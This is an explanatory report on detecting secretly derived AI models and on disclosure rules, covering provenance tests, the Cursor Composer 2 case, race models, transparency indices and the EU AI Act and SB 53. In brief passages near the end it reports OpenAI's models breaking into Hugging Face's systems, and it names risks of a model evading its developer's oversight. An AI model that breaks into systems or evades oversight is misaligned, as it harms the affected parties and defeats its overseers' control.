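| Chance that each planted reply survives further training | Chance of at least three matches |
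|---|---|
| 80% | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 32.2% |

The test is therefore reliable after moderate forgetting but poor after severe forgetting. The developer must add the fingerprint before release, because it cannot add one to copies that people have already downloaded. It should also leave a sealed record of the prompts with someone independent before then, so that it can prove it did not search for odd replies after a dispute began. Other labs can block the prompts once the developer reveals them in a dispute, so it may want to keep some in reserve.

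Investigators can also test models that have no planted fingerprint. One way is to choose prompts with many plausible continuations and count how often the suspect's next word matches the parent's. They repeat the test with several unrelated models for comparison. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the unrelated models match the parent about 40% of the time and the suspect matches it 55% of the time. Random variation in a sample of that size is about 1.5 percentage points, so luck alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

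Two models may give similar answers without sharing weights, because their developers trained on the same data or one trained on the other's outputs. The comparison models should therefore include some with similar training data, if the investigator can find any. Further training changes a model's answers most in the subjects it covers, so an investigator who suspects that a coding model was built from public weights should also ask it about other subjects.

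Another clue is the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Different developers' tokenizers often split the same text differently. Online services commonly charge by the token and report how many each request used. If a suspect service and a public model give the same counts for many unusual strings, they probably use the same tokenizer. A match is a good reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence that the service uses the public model's weights, since developers can reuse a public tokenizer and still train their own weights from scratch.

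### Why accurate tests still produce false accusations

Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations if hidden derivatives are rare. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, 20 of which are hidden derivatives of a particular public model. The test catches 95% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it would flag 19 derivatives and about 10 other models, so about a third of the flagged models would be falsely accused.

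| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden derivatives | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other models | 9.8 | 970.2 | 980 |
| All models | 28.8 | 971.2 | 1,000 |

About 9.8 of the 28.8 flags, or 34%, are false. If only two of the 1,000 models were hidden derivatives, 84% of the flags would be false, compared with 4% if 200 were. An investigator therefore needs to know roughly how common hidden derivatives are to judge how likely a flag is to be correct, and nobody has a good estimate for secret models.

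False matches become more likely when investigators don't know which parent to look for. If they compare an unrelated model with 50 possible parents, and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. They could reduce this to about 1% by requiring a p-value of 0.0002 for each comparison. An independence test needs at least 4,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that low, so 999 would not be enough.

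A second test helps if its errors differ from the first's. If the 28.8 flagged models in the table were given another test with the same error rates and independent errors, both tests would flag about 18 derivatives and 0.1 unrelated models. But two tests of a model's answers might both wrongly flag models that share training data but not weights, in which case the second would add little. Comparing the weights would be a better check, but the suspect model's developer would have to allow it or a court would have to order it.

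### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the public learned, without any provenance test, that a coding model had been built on an undisclosed base. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, had released the model, Composer 2, and presented it as its own frontier-level work. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the announcement omitted the base, Kimi K2.5, a public model from Moonshot.

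Within hours, a developer known as Fynn had used a program on their own computer to intercept the requests that Cursor sent to its servers. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The letters "rl" commonly stand for reinforcement learning. Fynn posted the discovery on X with the advice "At least rename the model ID", and the post received 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2.

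The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees, who it says investigated the model themselves. Both accounts may be true, but VentureBeat's is more specific about who found what and how. An internal name does not prove a model's origin, since a company can call a model anything, but Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said leaving the base out of the original announcement "was a miss" and that the company would name it next time.

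Cursor then described the work in its technical report. The company had compared several possible base models on their programming knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor continued the model's pretraining on mostly code data, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its product.

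| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

These are Cursor's own measurements. On CursorBench, the additional training took the model from well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2, to slightly ahead of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 for similar tasks, so the gain probably overstates the general improvement. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 using its own set-up, almost the same as Composer 2's score. Even so, Cursor started from public weights and, through private refinement, nearly matched the best closed models in one field.

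The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, as saying that only about a quarter of the computation spent on the final model came from the base, which leaves most of it to Cursor's own training. The Decoder reported the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, but Robinson referred to all the computation. The main text of the technical report does not break down the computation this way, so outsiders have to take the figure on trust.

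If Robinson was right, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot had used on the base. If Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens, that would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, and Cursor's share would be about 8.6 × 10²⁴. This is 86 times the threshold in the sample safety clause, which would have required Cursor to provide test results long before it finished training. In a legal dispute, Cursor might use its large share of the computation to argue that Composer 2 was mostly its own work, but it still began with Moonshot's weights.

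Kimi K2.5 was released under a modified MIT licence that permits commercial use, and VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had at first met the licence's attribution requirements. The earlier Kimi K2 licence required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor reportedly had more than $2 billion in annualised revenue, or about $167 million a month.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. It said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". The owner of a work can always grant separate permission on different terms, so this is strong evidence that Cursor was allowed to use the model. Moonshot did not say whether the arrangement released Cursor from having to display the name, or whether it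 had known about Composer 2 before the launch.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, again using Kimi K2.5 as the base. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports the company's statement that 85% of the computation went into additional training. If Cursor counted the base as before, its own training grew from about three times the base's computation to 5.7 times. As developers do more of the training themselves, outsiders can learn less about what a new model can do from the name of its base.

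### If the models had stayed internal

Fynn could intercept the request because Cursor's customers run its software on their own computers. If Anysphere had given Composer 2 only to its own programmers, the request would have stayed inside the company. Outsiders could not have sent the model test prompts or counted its tokens, and Cursor kept the weights private even after the launch. A planted fingerprint would not have helped Moonshot identify the model, because Moonshot could not have queried it.

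Some outsiders might still have known the model's parent. Cursor used Fireworks to run the model during reinforcement learning, and Fireworks' computers received the updated weights after every training step. But a business partner may have promised confidentiality, and a lab that trains public weights on its own hardware doesn't need such a partner. Employees would also know the parent but wouldn't necessarily reveal it. Outsiders might see other signs of a large training run, but these wouldn't necessarily identify the parent either.

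A congressional inquiry suggests how hard it is to learn about companies' internal use of models. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that two House committees wrote to the chief executives of Anysphere and Airbnb in April 2026. The committees asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had had with the developers. DoorDash also took part in the inquiry. The committees published their report in November, seven months after sending the letters.

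The committees learned of some uses that customers could not easily have detected. Airbnb said it had put models from Alibaba into its customer support operations, and DoorDash said it had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees relied on written submissions, documents and briefings from the companies. This worked because they already knew whom to ask and the companies answered, but a lab with something dangerous to hide might be unknown to them or might not answer.

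The committees still found it difficult to measure how widely American companies use Chinese models. They had figures from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens in its American requests. But OpenRouter has no record of use by companies that download a model and run it on their own computers. As Uren notes, the committees warned that such figures could "drastically understate" actual use.

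Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Anysphere told the committees that it was considering moving Cursor away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Reuters also reported that the Trump administration was considering whether to require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. Such a rule might have forced Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 at launch, but it would not apply to a lab that secretly improved an American model.

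## Deciding what must be disclosed and to whom

A company that has to name the Chinese model behind its product reveals little that anyone could misuse. But if Lab X has to publish its improved weights and the improvement is dangerous, doing so ends the secrecy by giving everyone the dangerous model, and nobody can recall it. Licences that require developers to publish internal changes, such as the Reciprocal Public License, would have this effect.

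In the 2010 forum debate, the opponent of publication feared that the hastiest group would be the first to switch on a public system. Slate Star Codex made the same point with a careful Dr. Good, who publishes early findings, and a Dr. Amoral, who runs them at once. But if Dr. Amoral makes the discovery first and keeps it secret, everyone else will be unprepared. A legislator drafting a disclosure rule cannot know which researcher will be ahead.

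### What to disclose, and to whom

The dilemma is hardest when disclosure means publishing everything. Lab X could instead share only some information, and only with certain people. Each cell in the table gives the main gain from a disclosure, then the main risk.

| | The public | A regulator | An outside evaluator | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Researchers and journalists start asking questions; rivals hear too | Officials know whom to question; a leak alerts rivals | Experts can ask for access; they cannot test anything yet | Rivals can propose a joint slowdown; they may speed up instead |
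| Capabilities | People can prepare; attackers learn what is possible | Officials can judge whether to step in; they may want the model for themselves | Experts can check Lab X's figures; they need access to do so | Rivals learn how much care they can afford; in a close race that may be very little |
| Safety measures | Many people can look for mistakes; attackers can look for ways round | Officials can demand improvements; they may lack the expertise to judge | Experts can criticise; they may go easy on a paying client | Rivals can copy good measures; the details may reveal the method |
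| Method | Scientists can check the work; anyone with enough computing power can repeat it | Officials can recognise similar projects; a leak spreads the recipe | Experts can spot flaws in the training; staff may take ideas to their next job | Rivals avoid duplicating work; Lab X loses the lead that gave it time for precautions |
| Code | Programmers can find faults; repeating the work becomes cheaper | Inspectors can compare the code with Lab X's account; thieves gain a second target | Experts can rerun parts of the training; the code may leak | Rivals can fix shared faults; they may all inherit one that nobody has found |
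| Weights | Anyone can study the model; anyone can misuse it, permanently | Officials can run their own tests; thieves gain a second target | Experts can examine the model's internals; the weights may leak | Power is more even; more teams can join the race |

Anything Lab X tells the public also reaches its rivals. Most of what a regulator needs to act is in the top three rows, while disclosing the bottom three would make Lab X's work much easier to copy. This seems to favour disclosing capabilities widely and weights narrowly, but researchers disagree about whether it is safe to let rivals know even about each other's capabilities.

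### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

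The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. One example has two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 54.9%, but its AI would work only 90% of the time. Its chance of ending up with a working AI would fall to 49.4%, so the cut would leave it worse off.

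If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/2. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by taking risks. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between them. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. Its expected payoff is then at most *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. These payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake, up to the maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12.

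The formulas give these risks of disaster for this case and two others:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A lab that can test its own models today knows much more, and a disclosure rule cannot remove that knowledge. The rule's effect is therefore closer to a move from the second column of figures to the third, which raises the danger for two hostile teams when ability matters a lot but lowers it when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners gains them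 more.

The number of teams can affect the risk more than what they know about each other. In the first case, publishing capabilities adds about 8 percentage points to the risk, but three extra teams add 33 even if capabilities stay private. Publishing weights can bring new teams into the race, which reporting test scores is much less likely to do. However, extra teams make the race safer when capabilities are private and *µ* is high enough, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

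The model leaves out a great deal. Commenters on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* argued that a team needs some safety just to build an AI that works in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The model also assumes that the teams know how many others are racing, which they would not if Lab X were working in secret.

### Which kinds of openness help

In the race model, openness means only knowing the teams' capabilities. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered what happens when developers also share their work. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. A leader in a close race cannot pause without losing its lead. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build once the rest of the system is working.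 A developer with a three-month lead would lose it by stopping to build the mechanism. It would also lose its lead by choosing a safe design that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

Bostrom reached a different verdict on each kind of openness:

- Sharing safety techniques is good, provided that not much else leaks with them.
- Openness about goals and governance is generally good. Developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners, which in the race model means a lower *e*.
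- Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It lets society prepare, but it may intensify the race. It also shows a government when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad.
- Openness about code and science could be harmful near the end of the race. It costs less early on, since the ideas would probably have spread by then anyway.

These verdicts suggest that a project could start open and close later. But people value openness partly as a guarantee that no small group will keep AI's benefits for itself, and that guarantee is weak if the developer can close the project later.

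Bostrom also favoured involving outsiders in safety work in particular, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do but less about whether it is safe, so they can deceive themselves about its safety for longer.

### The case against secrecy at the frontier

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness would make the AI race more dangerous. In April 2025 he explained his change of mind in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to automate their own research. Only a few dozen people would then work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings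 to take seriously. Even if the AI did exactly what that small group wanted, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo had also come to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless of what they heard, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

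He proposed a compromise in which the weights stay closed but outsiders learn much more. Once a company's models reached an agreed benchmark score, it would publish its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a documented argument that its systems are not endangering people, and let employees criticise it without clearance. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case and studying the models, though he was not confident in his specific proposals. One drawback is that 10,000 researchers would have many opportunities to distil a model from its answers. Monitoring would reduce that risk, but rivals could still gain more than they would from a list of scores.

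Bostrom and Kokotajlo would both open up safety work, and neither would publish everything about the most advanced systems. They disagree more about disclosing capabilities, largely because they make different assumptions about rivals and leaders. Keeping capabilities secret helps if rivals do not already know about them, would speed up if they found out, and face a leader who will use its lead to take precautions. Kokotajlo expects none of these conditions to hold. If he is right, secrecy keeps out useful criticism and gains very little. If rivals could work harder and the leader would pause, the danger described in the race model is real. The two also weigh different disasters. The race model counts only accidents, so its results do not reflect the possibility that a small group seizes power.

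A confidential report to a regulator avoids part of this disagreement, since rivals learn nothing unless the report leaks. Kokotajlo would probably still find it insufficient. He predicted that an AGI project would tell the White House early, so that the president would see a later whistleblower as a traitor. An official who already shares the secret is a weaker check, which is an argument for sending reports to more than one body.

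### What developers disclose voluntarily

AI companies have published research for years without being legally required to. When Bostrom was writing, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, partly because researchers who wanted to build a reputation preferred employers that let them publish. In February 2019, however, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full weights that November. Outsiders could look for misuse of the smaller versions before the larger ones came out, but OpenAI could not take back a version once it had released it.

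Staged release now often means gradually widening access to a closed model. Google, for example, describes testing first internally, then with trusted outsiders, and then with a small share of users. Lab X could stay at the internal stage indefinitely.

Many developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks, and safety frameworks, which say what level of risk would make the company add safeguards or hold a model back. Some let outsiders review their work, as Anthropic did with the evaluator METR in 2026. Laws now require some of these disclosures. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked what 13 companies disclosed about their flagship models:

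| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Stages of release | 7 |
| Other models it was derived from | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

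Companies publish capability scores because good scores attract customers. They have less reason to publish risk results, which may help people who want to sue. Outside pressure seems to get companies to disclose some things. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights, 11 had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. The index then led some companies to describe their protections for the first time.

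### The Transparency Index

The index awards one point for each of 100 disclosures.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. IBM had the highest score, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest with 14. OpenAI's score had fallen by 14 points since 2024, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

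The drop in the average may overstate the decline in openness, because the index changed between the years. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes the change in criteria when it compares the years. The companies assessed also changed, and a smaller share cooperated. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% of those contacted in 2025 did. The team had to search for information on six companies itself. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are firmer evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but it gave no figure in 2025. A compute threshold depends on this figure, and the companies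 thought to use the most computation were among the most secretive about it.

Open weights do not guarantee openness about anything else. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the others, but DeepSeek got only 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26.

A high score does not show that a company's statements are true or that its model is safe. Wan and colleagues assessed one released flagship model per company and excluded developers that had released no model in 2025, so Lab X would have no score if it used its model only internally. A company could also score 95 while running a stronger, undisclosed model.

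### Checking a disclosure by rebuilding the model

A regulator that receives a report from Lab X also needs to know whether the report is true. Hatta proposes that developers make their models rebuildable bit for bit. The idea comes from "reproducible builds" in ordinary software, where anyone can compile the published source and check that the result is identical to the program people download. For an AI model, an inspector would rerun the training from the developer's declared inputs and compare hashes of the weights.

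The developer would have to declare every input that shapes the weights, including the exact training data, the random seed and the hardware, and save the training state at regular checkpoints. If the AI changes its own training, the developer would have to log each change in a signed record that nobody can edit later. Hatta wants those changes to preserve the ability to rebuild the system, but admits this is an unsolved research problem.

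Even with identical inputs, training can give slightly different results because computers round their sums. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, each 0.4 is rounded away and the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the answer is 1,001. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and over a long training run the differences accumulate.

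Engineers can keep the order fixed, but this slows the computation. Hatta reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, got identical answers from an 8-billion-parameter model in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Another team, SGLang, reduced the loss to about 34% and extended the method to reinforcement learning. These figures are for running a model rather than training one. Hatta concedes that rebuilding a whole trillion-parameter model is too expensive for most organisations, and suggests that inspectors rebuild samples instead.

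Suppose Lab X has divided its training into 1,000 segments and given the inspector a hash of every checkpoint, but its records are false for 50 segments. An inspector who reruns 20 segments at random has about a 35% chance of missing all the false ones. Rerunning 60 segments lowers that chance to about 4% and takes roughly 6% of the original computation. Random sampling would usually miss a single false segment, so the inspector should always check the first segment. That would expose Lab X if it claimed to have started from random weights but had started from a public model.

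If Lab X published the package of inputs, anyone with enough computing power could use it to build the model. For a dangerous model, the inspector would therefore have to work in confidence on secure machines. Developers would also have to disclose far more than they do now. Even the open releases covered by Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lack the data recipes that outsiders would need to rebuild them.

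An inspector can check a model by rebuilding it only if someone has declared that model. Lab X could declare an ordinary model, supply every input honestly and pass the inspection with matching hashes, while keeping a more capable derivative on other machines. If Lab X declared nothing, the inspector would have no inputs to rebuild from and no weights to compare with the result.

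## Disclosure duties in current law

Nobody can check Lab X's account of its model unless something requires Lab X to give one. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 imposed disclosure duties on developers of the largest models, and New York's RAISE Act was due to follow on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had dropped a compulsory scheme in January 2025 and relied on a voluntary one. The three laws use broadly similar compute thresholds but different triggers, and only some clearly cover internal use.

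### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess does not qualify, however much computation was used to train it.

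The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. It makes no difference where the provider is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computation and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request;
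- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

Only the training summary has to go to the public.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computation in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run, so the notice may be due before the model exists. The notice must give the amount of computation to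 two significant figures and explain the estimate. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk, but it cannot rely on safeguards that it has added.

The EU AI Act's disclosure duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the European Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

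The threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the figure despite requests from experts and governments. A low threshold is more likely to cover a secret derivative of a large model, but it also gives the AI Office more models to supervise. The Office depends heavily on what providers declare. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that three civil society groups asked EU leaders in November 2026 for the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computation.

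### Which open models are exempt

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model or appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about the data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

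To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission accepts licences that require attribution or the same terms for derivatives, so MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL should pass. It rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The Llama and Kimi K3 licences should fail because each requires some companies to reach a separate agreement.

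Licences that restrict use are harder to classify. One paragraph of the Commission's guidelines allows no restrictions on use except requirements to give attribution and to redistribute under matching terms. Another accepts specific safety terms if they are proportionate to a serious risk and based on objective criteria. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would probably qualify under the second paragraph, but a long list of vaguely worded bans might not.

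The exemption would not apply to Lab X if it sold access to a closed derivative, because Lab X would not be releasing its own model under an open licence. This would be true whatever the base model's licence terms.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify how much someone must change a model to take on a provider's duties, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. It then has to document only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

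The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. A fixed threshold would therefore cover modest changes to large models but miss bigger changes to small ones. The Commission conceded in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold, but expected more to do so later.

Suppose Lab X starts from a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the one-third threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If Lab X adds 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, or 27% of the original compute, it stays below the threshold and normally has no duties as a provider, even though it has used 80 times the compute that would normally bring a model trained from scratch under the Act. If it adds 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the original compute, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk once it places the model on the EU market.

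The first result is less secure than it looks:

- **Unknown bases.** The original developer may not have disclosed its computation. If Lab X cannot reasonably find or estimate the figure, and the base has systemic risk, the line falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding 8 × 10²⁴ would then make Lab X a provider.
- **Rough estimates.** The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A lab that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might really have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the line.
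- **Large gains from little training.** The guidelines' underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computation is only an indicator, so the Commission could argue that a marked gain in dangerous skills makes Lab X a provider anyway.

A model can also change substantially through a series of modifications that each stay below the one-third threshold. If four unconnected labs each added 30% to the computation behind the model they received, the last model would have about 2.9 times as much behind it as the first, yet none of the labs would have passed the threshold. The guidelines do not explain how to treat such a chain. They also let a developer that uses distillation leave the computation used to train the "parent" model out of its count. A lab could train a student model on another system's answers and count only the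 computation used to train the student and to generate any non-public training data.

Cursor's modification of Kimi K2.5, Composer 2, was large enough to make Cursor a provider. By the earlier estimate, Moonshot used about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Kimi K2.5 and Cursor added about 8.6 × 10²⁴, roughly nine times the amount required. When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines also count the compute used to train those weights towards the new model's total. That gives Composer 2 about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The estimate is too rough to settle whether Cursor owed a notice, but it shows how two developers can each stay below the threshold and together produce a model above it.

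The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

### Models that never reach the EU market

All these duties apply only if a model reaches the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether internal deployment can count. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites this finding and warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act.

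The case for excluding models that developers use only internally starts with the wording of the EU AI Act. The Act covers an AI *system*, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it, when a developer places it on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the developer's own use. For general-purpose *models*, the Act mentions only placing on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

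In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) considers the best argument for applying the Act's model duties inside a lab to be one based on the system that contains the model. A model is of little use inside a lab until engineers connect it to tools, code and computing power, which makes it part of a system. If staff in the EU can use that system, the lab has arguably put it into service there. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties for models would then apply.

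The main obstacle is in the same recital, which exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, but with the same limits. Pistillo cites that example to support a broader reading, but the limits make it much weaker support. The Act also exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

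Lab X's position would therefore depend on how it uses the model. If it uses the model to write software for customers, that use may be essential to a product. If it uses the model to break into Europeans' computers, it affects their rights and would have trouble calling the process purely internal. Its claim to an exemption would be strongest if it used the model only to design a more capable successor, although such use is among the main reasons for concern about internal deployment. If Lab X had no staff, customers or other activity in the EU, the Act would probably not apply.

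### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California has applied rules written with internal use in mind. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

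The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model bypasses the developer's oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Office must keep these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from public records requests.

Other duties begin when a developer deploys a model, which under SB 53 means making it available to third parties. Every frontier developer must then publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The report need not name the base model, so Lab X could leave out that it started from public weights. Frontier developers of any size must also report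 critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, including incidents from internal use.

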